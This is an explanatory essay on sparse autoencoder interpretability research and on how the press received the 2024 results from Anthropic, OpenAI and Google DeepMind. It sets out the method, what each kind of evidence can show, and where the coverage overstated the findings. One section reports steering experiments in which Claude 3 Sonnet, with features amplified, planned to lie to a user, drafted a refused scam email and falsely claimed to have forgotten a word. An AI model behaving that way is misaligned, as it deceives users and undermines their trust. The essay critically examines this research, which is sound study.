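# How the press and researchers received sparse autoencoder results, 2023 to 2026

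## What sparse autoencoders do and what counts as evidence for them

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into many separate parts. People can name some of these parts, such as one that becomes active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge and another that becomes active on DNA sequences. In 2024 three AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published examples from large models, and newspapers and magazines presented them as a look inside the "black box". Whether the results gave such a look, and how researchers judged that description, depends largely on which claim is tested, because a striking example supports some claims about a sparse autoencoder and has no bearing on others.

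### Why single neurons are hard to read

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose inner workings they do not understand. A language model's developers can read every number the network computes while it processes a text (the activations), and they can silence or stimulate any part and watch what changes. But according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, researchers know the arithmetic exactly and still do not know why it produces the behaviour they see. Journalists have used the phrase "black box", and it also appears in Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, a brochure promoting this research to businesses.

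Researchers mostly can't understand a network by examining one neuron at a time, though that is the obvious approach. A neuron is a single unit that outputs one number. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Knowing that this one is active gives very little information about what the model is processing.

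The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, meaning its own pattern across many neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, they interfere with each other, and one active concept looks like a faint trace of several others. This interference does little harm if each concept is rare, since two of them are seldom active at the same time.

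Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in a very small network that had to represent five properties of its input in two dimensions. When the properties were common, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warned it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

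A neuron can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally likely situations, each calling for a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the model predicts the right word there and splits its probability evenly among three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the model always splits its probability evenly between two words, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, even though there is no superposition. In the 2025 review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and 27 colleagues still considered it an open question whether the superposition hypothesis is true or merely useful.

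### How a sparse autoencoder works

If the hypothesis is right, it should be possible to find a set of directions such that adding a few of them together in the right amounts reproduces any activation the model produces. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) makes this argument and identifies the task as sparse dictionary learning, citing work from 1997. The task requires recovering a long list of numbers from a shorter one, which is possible because nearly all the numbers in the long list are zero. Exact solutions take a great deal of computation, and a sparse autoencoder approximates them with much less. Bricken and colleagues chose it partly because a stronger algorithm might find patterns that the model itself cannot use.

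The procedure starts by running the language model on a large body of text and recording its activations at one chosen point, for every token (a word or piece of a word). Call one such record x. An encoder multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero, an operation known as ReLU. This gives a list f, usually much longer than x, with one number for each feature. A decoder then multiplies each feature's number by that feature's direction and adds everything up, to give a reconstruction x̂. In the basic form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out:

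f = ReLU(Ex + e)

x̂ = Df + d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

E and D are the encoder and decoder matrices, e and d are the constants, and the columns of D are the feature directions. In the loss, the squared distance measures reconstruction error, and the sum is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Training adjusts E, D, e and d to make the loss small over billions of tokens. The directions keep a fixed length because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking the numbers in f and lengthening the directions to match. Some later versions drop the penalty and instead limit how many features can be active.

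A feature, then, is one unit of the autoencoder together with its direction (some papers say "latent"), and the full set is a dictionary.

An invented example shows what the two parts of the loss do. A layer has two neurons, and the model represents three concepts as directions in it: bridges as (0.6, 0.8), contracts as (0.6, −0.8) and genes as (−1, 0). Text about a bridge, with the concept at strength 5, produces the activations (3, 4). Text about a contract at the same strength produces (3, −4). The first neuron's activation is 3 in both cases, so that neuron alone cannot distinguish bridges from contracts.

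Now build an autoencoder with three features in exactly those directions, put the same numbers in the encoder and set the constants to zero. On (3, 4) the encoder computes:

- bridges: 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
- contracts: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4, which ReLU turns into 0
- genes: −1 × 3 = −3, which also becomes 0

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), a perfect reconstruction, so the loss is just the penalty, which is 0.5 when λ is 0.1. A dictionary whose features copied the two neurons would also reconstruct (3, 4) perfectly, but with two active features, at 3 and 4, and a loss of 0.7. The difference of 0.2 pushes training towards the bridge direction, without any labels identifying bridges.

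In the same example, the scheme breaks down if a text concerns both bridges and genes at strength 5. The activations are then (−2, 4), and the encoder outputs 2 for each concept instead of 5. The reconstruction is (−0.8, 1.6), with a squared error of 7.2. The scheme relies on such coincidences being rare.

A low loss is limited evidence that a sparse autoencoder has found a model's real features. Chanin (2026) observes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that nobody knows the "true features" of a language model, so researchers can't check a dictionary against them. They can, however, make artificial activations from directions they have chosen. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using 3,200 directions in a 100-dimensional space, some common but most rare. Four kinds of sparse autoencoder each captured about 71% of the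 variation in the activations, but three of them found only 7 to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them the most common ones, and the fourth found 43%. Karvonen and colleagues also note that a dictionary of unlimited size could reconstruct everything perfectly without explaining anything, by having one feature for every possible input.

### Four claims and the evidence each needs

Since the loss does not settle the matter, the case for a dictionary has to come from looking at its features and using them. Four claims are easy to run together here:

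1. A feature has a readable label.
2. Steering the feature changes the model's output in a way that fits the label.
3. Most features in the dictionary are like it.
4. The dictionary helps with a practical task better than a baseline does.

After training, a person or a language model labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and describing what they share. A good label needs both specificity, meaning the concept is present when the feature is active, and sensitivity, meaning the feature is active when the concept is present. Bricken and colleagues checked both for a feature they labelled "Arabic script". Specificity was high, since such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Sensitivity was less consistent. In the random examples they looked at, the feature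 was inactive on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic-script feature was active there instead.

Arabic letters can be recognised by their character codes, but deception and flattery have no such code, which makes it especially hard to measure sensitivity, or how reliably a feature fires when its concept is present. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's May 2024 report, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) scored specificity for a few features and left sensitivity mostly to later work. A page of top examples cannot measure sensitivity because it contains only texts on which the feature fired. Even if every example is a harmful request, the feature may not fire on other harmful requests. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested sensitivity without relying on a label. They had a language model write new texts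 resembling a feature's examples and counted how many made the feature fire. Sharkey and colleagues raise a more basic worry, that top examples often suggest a plausible label even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

With millions of features, researchers need to grade labels in bulk, and they usually do this with an automated interpretability score. A language model writes a label from some of the feature's examples, then uses it to predict which passages in a new set will activate the feature. The score is the share of predictions it gets right. The new set mixes passages that activate the feature with random ones, which probably makes the test lenient towards labels that are too broad. For a feature that activates on cats, "animals" will score nearly as well as "cats" if the random passages rarely mention an animal. The score also varies between runs. Chanin graded one dictionary five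 times and concluded that a difference between two single runs has to reach about 0.016, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be meaningful.

Testing a claim about steering requires an intervention, because descriptions of texts only show that a feature and a concept occur together. Steering means raising or lowering a feature's activation while the model runs. In the invented case above, setting the bridge feature to 10 during a text about contracts would turn (3, −4) into (9, 4), and the rest of the model would use the new values. Researchers need to compare outputs with and without the change, on enough prompts to rule out a chance result, and check what else changed. They can also test a feature by switching it off. When Bricken and colleagues set their Arabic feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, and the tokens it predicted better were punctuation marks that other scripts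 share.

This is real causal evidence, and I think it is fair to call it the best part of the case for individual features.

Changing a model's behaviour by adjusting a feature does not show that the feature covers the whole concept. Karvonen and colleagues note that adjusting a few features can be enough to change behaviour even when the model has spread the concept over many.

A good label or a dramatic steering result for one feature is not evidence about the rest of the dictionary. Showcased features are chosen for display, and presenting the most favourable ones as if they were typical is cherry-picking. To show that most features resemble the showcased ones, researchers need a random sample, graders who do not know where each item came from, and a comparison, such as neurons graded the same way. They also need to report how many features they left out, because dictionaries contain dead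 features, which never become active over a large sample of text, and studies often set aside features that are awkward to test. Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a dictionary of about a million and kept 2,061 after removing those that fired too rarely or that stopped firing once the surrounding text was cut short. Their findings therefore apply to about a fifth of the sample, and they say that the filter may favour simpler features.

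The claim about practical tasks requires the most evidence. Testing it takes a downstream task, which can be stated and scored without mentioning interpretability, such as flagging harmful requests. It also takes a baseline, an existing and usually simpler method run on the same task. The standard baseline for detecting a concept is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one concept directly from the model's activations. In the invented example, a probe for bridges would learn how to weigh the two neurons from texts marked "bridge" and "not bridge", without using a dictionary. Sharkey and colleagues rank fair comparison with baselines, on real tasks that are not cherry-picked, as the highest standard for an interpretability tool, and they found such comparisons uncommon as of January 2025. Google DeepMind ran a test of this kind before changing its priorities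 in March 2025.

Probes can also rely on accidental patterns in the labelled examples, so a serious comparison includes out-of-distribution data, which is test data of a different kind from the training data. Another weakness is that they find only what somebody already knew to look for and could label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so its defenders can reasonably say that a comparison on a known, labelled concept favours the probe. But if the advantage of a sparse autoencoder is finding things nobody thought to look for, it still has to meet the same standard. The evidence has to be a discovery that people can verify by other means and that simpler search methods, given the same effort, did not find.

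## What the 2023 and 2024 reports showed and how they chose their examples

In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on it and studied one of them, with 4,096 features, in detail. They first presented a handful of features, including one for Arabic, to show that readable features exist. They called these examples cherry-picked, and then turned to the rest of the dictionary.

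Before grading, Bricken and colleagues set aside 168 dead features and 292 that were active on less than one example in a million, together about 11% of the dictionary. A single rater, Adam Jermyn, then scored 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. A neuron with several unrelated meanings can seem to have only one if the rater sees only the texts on which it is most active, so he graded passages from the whole range of activation strengths, in 412 batches. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, and a 0 meant he could not even guess what the neuron stood for. The team considered scores above 8 quite interpretable, though they admitted this cut-off was very subjective.

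Jermyn was also one of the paper's authors. Anthropic's public summary mentioned a blinded human evaluator, but not that he had helped write the paper. Relying on a single rater with a stake in the result is a weakness, but the test was blind and had a comparison group, and an automated test gave a similar result. In that test, Anthropic's language model Claude read the label for a feature or neuron and judged which tokens it would make more likely, from an even mix of right and wrong ones. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons. Anthropic concluded that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, namely getting the method to work on a much larger model.

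### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic published that attempt on 21 May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model that the public was already using. They recorded activations halfway through the model, from the residual stream, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. They trained three dictionaries and counted a feature as dead if it stayed inactive over 10 million tokens. The last column here follows from the other two:

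| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only a little over four times as many that ever activated. In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

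Some of the growth in larger dictionaries came from splitting existing features into narrower ones, so the number of live features is not the number of concepts. The 1M dictionary had one feature for San Francisco, the 4M dictionary had two and the 34M dictionary had eleven, each for something narrower. Larger dictionaries also had features for concepts that the smaller ones lacked, including a group about earthquakes.

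Templeton and colleagues also found features for only about 60% of London's boroughs in the largest dictionary, although Sonnet could list them all when asked. Their rule of thumb, based on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, was that a concept has an even chance of getting its own feature if its frequency in the text is slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. A missing feature does not always mean missing information, because several broader features can together specify one thing. For example, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

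### How Anthropic chose the features on display

Templeton and colleagues refer to 133 features by number in their paper's text, not counting those that appear only in charts. Of these, 83 come from the largest dictionary, or roughly one in 140,000 of its live features. Nobody could print 12 million features, so the small share is not a fault in itself, but it matters how the team chose them.

The researchers mostly began with a concept, wrote a prompt about it, and looked at which features were most active. Often these features concerned punctuation or particular words, so the researchers also used sets of prompts, keeping features that were active on all of them and discarding those that were active on contrasting prompts. They found other features by looking at the neighbours of one they already liked, or by estimating which features had the most influence on an answer. These methods are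 sensible for finding a particular kind of feature among millions, but not for finding typical ones.

Templeton and colleagues wrote that they chose their first four examples (the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure) for their straightforward interpretations and did not intend them as representative. For each feature they displayed, they printed passages from the 20 texts that activated it most. To check the specificity of the first four, they had Claude 3 Opus, a larger Anthropic model, rate about 1,000 activating examples of each on a scale from 0, for irrelevant, to 3, for a clean match with the label. Strong activations matched the labels better than weak ones did. For instance, the bridge feature was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

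*Scaling Monosemanticity* tested sensitivity much less extensively. The researchers gave Sonnet the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature had the highest average activation in every case. They explained that a wider test was hard because they had no unbiased way to produce texts about a concept, and because a feature may stand for something narrower than its label. If it does, the label is also partly wrong.

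Some of the individual studies are careful. In one, a feature was active on a variable misspelt as "rihgt" in Python code. To check whether the feature was specific to Python or responded to typing errors in general, the researchers tried similar bugs in two other programming languages, where it was active, and typing errors in English prose, where it was not. It was also active on division by zero. When they increased its activation during correct code, Sonnet invented an error message. When they set its activation far below zero during faulty code, Sonnet predicted the output the code would have had without the bug. They labelled the feature "code error" and added that it probably covers only some kinds of error.

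Another example was a small demonstration of reasoning in which Sonnet had to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The researchers switched off the active features one at a time. The five that mattered most to the answer "Sacramento" were for Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. This looks very much like the steps a person would take, but Templeton and colleagues called the example "somewhat cherry-picked". For some other prompts, the same procedure mainly found features tied to the wording of the question or the answer, with no interesting intermediate steps.

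### The random sample

Templeton and colleagues put off strong claims, such as that most features are interpretable, until a later part of the paper, where they sampled features at random and compared them with neurons. They inspected 50 features and 50 neurons by hand, and the neurons seemed significantly less interpretable, typically because they were active in several unrelated contexts. They also used Claude 3 Opus to compute automated interpretability scores for 100 features and 100 neurons, and the features scored significantly better on average. On the 0-to-3 scale, random features were also more specific than random neurons from the previous layer.

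"Scaling Monosemanticity" also tested whether the dictionary's features simply duplicated individual neurons. For 82% of a random sample of features from the 1M dictionary, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature.

All of this supports the view that features are easier to interpret than neurons. It gives much less support to the claim that most features are like the showcased ones, because neurons scored so poorly (the median neuron in the 2023 test scored zero) that features could beat them without being clear. Templeton and colleagues plotted the scores but did not state in the text what share of random features had a clear meaning, and they did not say whether the manual inspection was blind. Readers could examine 1,000 randomly selected features from each dictionary in an online catalogue. Other researchers later tested how typical the published features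 were.

### Features for deception, and what Anthropic's researchers said about them

Of the 133 features, 90 appear in an appendix of features that might matter for safety, and Claude wrote most of their descriptions. The appendix's headings are broad. "Deception and social manipulation" covers features for people fooling others and for biding one's time, but also one for expressions of empathy and one for text that expresses an opinion. The researchers labelled another feature "treacherous turns", a phrase from discussions of AI that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act. This feature was strongly active on a complaint about companies that introduce advertisements once they dominate a market.

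Steering produced the most dramatic results. When the researchers set a secrecy feature to five times its highest observed value, the notes Sonnet wrote before answering included a plan to lie to the user. When they turned up a scam-email feature, it drafted a scam email that it would normally have refused to write. They also asked Sonnet to forget a word. It cannot do this, but by default it claimed that it had. When they raised a feature for internal conflict, it revealed the word and explained that it could not forget. This example used a single prompt, which they had picked because it reliably drew an untruthful answer.

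Templeton and colleagues repeatedly warned readers not to infer much from these features. Knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things, and the human writing a model is trained on contains many stories of betrayal. They wrote that "the present work does not show that any features are actually useful for safety". Forcing a behaviour also doesn't show that the model tends towards it. Interesting results usually required setting a feature to values outside the range it reached on ordinary text, and at around 100 times its maximum on such text, Sonnet typically produced nonsense.

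The paper also includes a small comparison with a simpler steering method that needs no dictionary. The researchers took one or two texts with a concept and, usually, one or two without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the steering direction. This worked about as well as the feature in two of seven cases and did not usefully steer the model in the other five. But they had chosen the seven from cases where steering with a feature had already succeeded, which biases the comparison in favor of features. They acknowledged that simpler methods might do as well or better with more examples, and left a rigorous comparison to future work.

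Templeton and colleagues list many limitations, some of which are hard to reconcile with the optimism of 2023 about engineering. They thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Sonnet, and that finding the rest with current methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. They had trained the dictionaries on text that contained none of the chat-style exchanges people use the model for. Some concepts are probably spread across several layers, which a dictionary for one layer can't fully capture. Most importantly, they were unsure whether lowering the training loss brought them closer to what they cared about. In the abstract to a 2026 edition of the paper, they say more bluntly that they lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether the features faithfully capture what the model computes.

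### The public summary and the brochure

Most people saw these results in a shorter form. In a summary for general readers, Anthropic announced that it had identified how millions of concepts are represented inside Claude Sonnet, and called this the "first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". Counting each live feature as a concept is generous, because eleven of them concern San Francisco. Anthropic also left out the dead features, the variance the dictionaries did not explain, the random sample, and the fact that the researchers had picked the bridge because it was easy to interpret.

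The two texts differ most on faithfulness. Anthropic told the public that the steering results made the features "likely to be a faithful part of how the model internally represents the world". Steering does show that a direction can change the output, at least for the features tested. But the researchers could not evaluate the larger question of whether the dictionary is faithful to the model's own workings.

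Anthropic did include caveats in the summary. It wrote that the features were a small subset of what the model had learned, that finding a full set would cost too much, and that nobody had yet shown that the safety features could improve safety. It also wrote that a feature for flattery means Claude could flatter, not that it will. Most of these caveats came in the closing paragraphs, well after the announcement of a "significant advance".

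Anthropic went further in *Unlocking AI understanding*, its undated brochure for businesses, writing that interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model arrived at a specific output, which would help companies in regulated industries such as finance. The closest thing to an audit trail in the research paper is the Kobe Bryant example. Anthropic did say in the brochure that the research was at an early stage and that much work remained before the techniques were practical.

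### Golden Gate Claude

Later in the week of the paper's release, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the bridge feature turned up. It stayed online for 24 hours.

The paper describes the method. At each token, the researchers split the activations x into the autoencoder's reconstruction and whatever the reconstruction missed. They set one feature to a chosen value c, left the missed part alone, added the two back together and let the rest of the model run. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, the whole operation comes down to

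x′ = x + (c − f)d

where f is the feature's normal activation and d is its direction. In a conversation that has nothing to do with bridges, f is zero, so the model simply gets c times the bridge direction added to its activations at every token. The steering itself is thus very simple, and what the dictionary contributes is the direction. In the paper, c was ten times the feature's highest observed value, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic did not state the setting for the public version.

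According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the model would suggest spending ten dollars on driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll, and would answer a request for a love story with a tale about a car that longed to cross the bridge. Users reached the model through a small bridge icon on Claude's website. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in his own *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked for names for a pet pelican, and the model first suggested "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color".

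Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to play a role or trained it further on texts about bridges, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change". The intervention was precise in that it altered one feature at one point in the model, but its effects were less precise, since the model mentioned the bridge in answers to most questions, whether or not it was relevant. As evidence, the demonstration only let users outside the laboratory check that this feature did what its label suggested.

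### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4 and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope

OpenAI followed in June 2024 with *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), which described a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. The researchers trained the dictionary on 40 billion tokens and capped the number of active features at each token instead of penalising activity. With this and other changes, only 7% of the features were dead by Anthropic's definition. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which had twice as many features in total.

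"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" was also unusually direct about how much its dictionary missed. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the reconstruction, the model's predictions became about as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage from using the reconstruction with the damage from setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations does so much harm that even a bad reconstruction scores well. A journalist could have quoted either number accurately and given readers opposite impressions.

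Gao and colleagues reported that they could quickly recognise patterns in many features, even in randomly chosen activating texts, but they warned that this can create an "illusion" of interpretability. In earlier research, for example, the label "stop" had scored well for a feature that was active only at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". They expected such mistakes to become more serious as dictionaries grow and features become more specific.

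Their choice of examples reflects the warning. They showed a success next to a failure, using a method that takes little compute and describes a feature as a set of word patterns. For one feature, 97% of the patterns' predictions of activity were right, and the patterns caught 56% of the cases in which the feature was active. For the other, the figures were 6% and 5%. The method cannot express abstract ideas, so a low score may reflect the method rather than the feature, and they said that running the same check on labels in ordinary English still took too much compute. Another of their tests looked for features matching 61 known distinctions, such as the sentiment or language of a text. They conceded that this test relies on strong assumptions about which features a model should have.

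Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope in July 2024, mainly as a set of tools for other researchers. It consisted of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, with over 30 million features in total. Anthropic and OpenAI had kept the inner workings of Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 private, but anyone could download Gemma 2, so outside researchers could run the model with its autoencoders and choose which features to look at.

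## How the press described the results in 2024

The New York Times, Wired and TIME all ran articles about Anthropic's paper on Claude 3 Sonnet around 21 May 2024, the day it came out. Kevin Roose's article in the Times had the headline "A.I.'s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious". Steven Levy's in Wired was called "AI Is a Black Box. Anthropic Figured Out a Way to Look Inside", and Billy Perrigo's in TIME was called "No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work. A New Discovery Could Change That". Shorter pieces followed over the next ten days. Journalists later covered OpenAI's report in June and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope in November.

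Most headlines described the work as looking, peering, mapping or shining a light, and Roose's was modest. Hardly anyone wrote that Anthropic had opened the black box. When Levy asked Anthropic's researchers whether they had solved the black box problem, he got "an instant and unanimous no". He described the result as a crack in the box and reported reservations from David Bau of Northeastern University, who had no part in the work.

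Opening paragraphs went further. VentureBeat wrote in *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* that "for the first time, researchers have been able to get a glimpse" of the AI mind. Anthropic claimed only to be the first to look in detail inside a large model that the public was using. Researchers had been looking inside smaller models for years. In his newsletter article *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2024) described a paper from the year before on how the older model GPT-2 answers questions about capital cities. The model holds each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for France from the list for Paris gives a list that turns any country into its capital, so adding it to the list for Italy gives Rome.

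Among other reservations, Levy reported in Wired that researchers have to be looking for a feature in order to find it. This is wrong as a description of training, since nobody gives a sparse autoencoder a list of concepts. But it fairly describes what happened after training, when Anthropic's researchers had millions of unlabelled features and found most of the ones they displayed by writing prompts about a concept they already had in mind. A worry that the resulting picture will be incomplete is justified, but searching harder would not have fixed that, because a search can't find a feature that the autoencoder never learned.

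### Brain scans and "collections of neurons"

In TIME, Perrigo relied on the brain-scan comparison more than anyone else. He began by describing AI models as black boxes and raising the worry that nobody can be sure a system is safe without knowing how it works. He then wrote that Anthropic had made "a breakthrough toward solving this problem" with a technique for "essentially scanning the 'brain' of an AI model".

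Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Perrigo that the steering experiments suggested progress towards "an X-ray, or an MRI". He wanted to study a model as an object, "like scanning the brain instead of interviewing someone". Anthropic also compared its technique to MRI and EEG in its *Interpretability info sheet*, a general explainer. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a legal blog, called the technique "somewhat akin to a CAT scan".

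Amodei's contrast between scanning and interviewing makes a reasonable point, because a model could give reassuring answers for bad reasons. But neuroscientists need MRI because they can't read the state of every neuron in a living brain, while Claude's developers could already read every activation exactly and lacked only an interpretation of the numbers. Anthropic wrote in its public post that "Opening the black box doesn't necessarily help", because there is only a long list of numbers inside. By that account, the new result was a partial interpretation of one layer of the model, and nobody knew how to check its accuracy.

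Perrigo described the features as "collections of neurons" and wrote that the researchers could make Claude produce insecure code "by stimulating those neurons". Specialists used similar shorthand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of "neuron clusters" in *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper*, and Anthropic wrote of "a specific combination of neurons" when it introduced Golden Gate Claude.

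"Combination" is defensible, but "collection" suggests a group of neurons that belongs to one concept, which is roughly the view researchers had to abandon. In the invented example used earlier, bridges were (0.6, 0.8) and contracts were (0.6, −0.8), so both concepts use the same two neurons and differ only in the sign of the second. Suppressing "the bridge neurons" would therefore wipe out contracts too, which subtracting the bridge direction would not do. Perrigo explained further down that a single neuron can respond to semicolons, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge. He then wrote that Anthropic got around this by looking for groups of neurons that all fire in response to a specific concept, which again makes the method sound like a search for concepts chosen in advance.

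Lee's version was closer to the mathematics. He called the features vectors, explained that each layer of the model adds to a running total, and wrote that Anthropic made Golden Gate Claude by adding a bridge vector to the model's representation of every word. The steering formula reduces to exactly this when a conversation has nothing to do with bridges. He made a small error about timing, writing that the demonstration was online for the first 24 hours after the research came out. Anthropic put it up later that week.

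Other descriptions misstated what a feature is. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that the researchers had found neuron-like "nodes" that the program "associated with" features, as if nodes and features were separate things inside Claude. VentureBeat wrote that Anthropic was uncovering "pathways in the model's brain". A pathway would be a sequence of steps from question to answer, but the dictionaries recorded the model's state at a single point halfway through. Anthropic wrote in its post that its researchers had the features but still needed to find the circuits, the connections through which the model uses them.

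TIME also overstated the steering results for safety. Perrigo listed features for bias, fraud, toxic speech and manipulation, and wrote that "by suppressing each of these collections of neurons" the researchers could alter the model's behaviour. In the safety examples that Anthropic described in its post, the researchers instead turned up features for scam emails and flattery, and Claude then produced both. A safety engineer would want evidence that turning a feature down prevents misbehaviour, which is much harder to show because the model may have other ways of producing the same output.

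### Ten million features, or sixteen million

GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* reported that Anthropic's researchers had disclosed "10 million 'features'" in a blog post. Anthropic's post has only "millions". GZERO's figure is fairly close to the roughly 11.7 million live features in the largest dictionary, but a reader who followed its reference could not have confirmed it.

VentureBeat reported that, according to Anthropic, the researchers had identified millions of features out of "the relative billions" in the largest models at the time. The research paper gave no such total, and Axios quoted its statement that "We don't have an estimate of how many features there are". Nobody had counted them in 2024, but billions may turn out to be about right, given how many live features a dictionary seems to need before it includes rare concepts.

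In June, Tom's Guide's *Nobody knows how ChatGPT thinks* reported that OpenAI's researchers "have found 16 million features in GPT-4". This figure is not comparable with the 10 million GZERO reported for Anthropic's model. The 16 million is the full size of OpenAI's dictionary, including dead features, while the 10 million appears to be a count of live features only. Counted the same way as OpenAI's, Anthropic's figure would be about 34 million.

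The word "found" is misleading here too, because researchers choose the size of a dictionary before they train it. OpenAI could have chosen 8 million or 32 million features instead of 16 million, though more of them might have been dead. The number mainly reflects that choice, and any discoveries are in what the features respond to. None of these journalists explained this.

### Which caveats reached readers

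Most of the journalists included caveats, usually late in the article. Perrigo wrote in the ninth of his fourteen paragraphs that the research was at an early stage. In the thirteenth, he wrote that Anthropic was nowhere near finding all the features, that finding the rest would take more computing power than training Claude had, and that nobody yet knew whether the safety-related features could reliably make a model safer. He put the cost of that training at "tens or hundreds of millions of dollars".

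Axios put its caveats under the heading "Yes, but", the fourth of five labelled blocks in its article. They included a useful one of its own, that researchers may have to catalogue the features of each language model separately. VentureBeat gave its main caveat early, in the fourth paragraph. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI interpretability research shines a light into the black box* quoted Anthropic's sentence about cost in full, under a subheading that described the light as only a candle. GZERO's only caveat was the word "claim", and it told readers that AI companies might "soon have much more control over their creations".

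Some journalists weakened Anthropic's caveat about how much computation the method would need. Anthropic had written that the computation needed to find a full set of features would "vastly exceed" the computation used to train the model. TIME reported only that it would take more than training had, and Axios reported that it "might" take more. The Decoder quoted Anthropic's wording, including "vastly".

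VentureBeat also made an admission by Anthropic sound like a promise by cutting a quotation short. Its article ended with Anthropic's words "but the work has really just begun", after a sentence about how interpretability would make models safer. In Anthropic's post, those words introduce a list of what was still missing, including proof that the safety features could improve safety.

Nearly all the caveats that appeared in press coverage were about quantity. The researchers had found some features, but there were many more, and finding the rest would be expensive. A reader could reasonably conclude that the method worked and needed a bigger budget. In the research paper, Templeton and colleagues raised a more basic doubt that more money would not resolve. They were unsure whether lowering the training loss brought them closer to what they cared about. Axios came closest to reporting this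 doubt. It quoted the paper's aside on whether finding all the features is "even the right frame", which its writer must have found by reading beyond the public post.

Chris Olah, who led Anthropic's interpretability team, told TIME that really understanding AI systems "would require a lot of progress", and that with such understanding "we might be able to say when these models actually are safe", or whether they only appear to be. He was much bolder in the quote that ended Perrigo's article, where he said that interpretability had historically been on "its own island", with only a distant hope of connecting to AI safety, and added, "I think that's no longer true."

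Perrigo took this to mean that the research proved the usefulness of Olah's field to AI safety. In the paper, Olah's own team explicitly did not claim that any of the features were useful for safety. The two statements are consistent if "connect" means only that researchers had found features about deception or bias in a model people were using, which they had, but a TIME reader was unlikely to take the word so narrowly. In July, Olah described the remaining obstacles in "The Next Five Hurdles", part of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal notes for other researchers.

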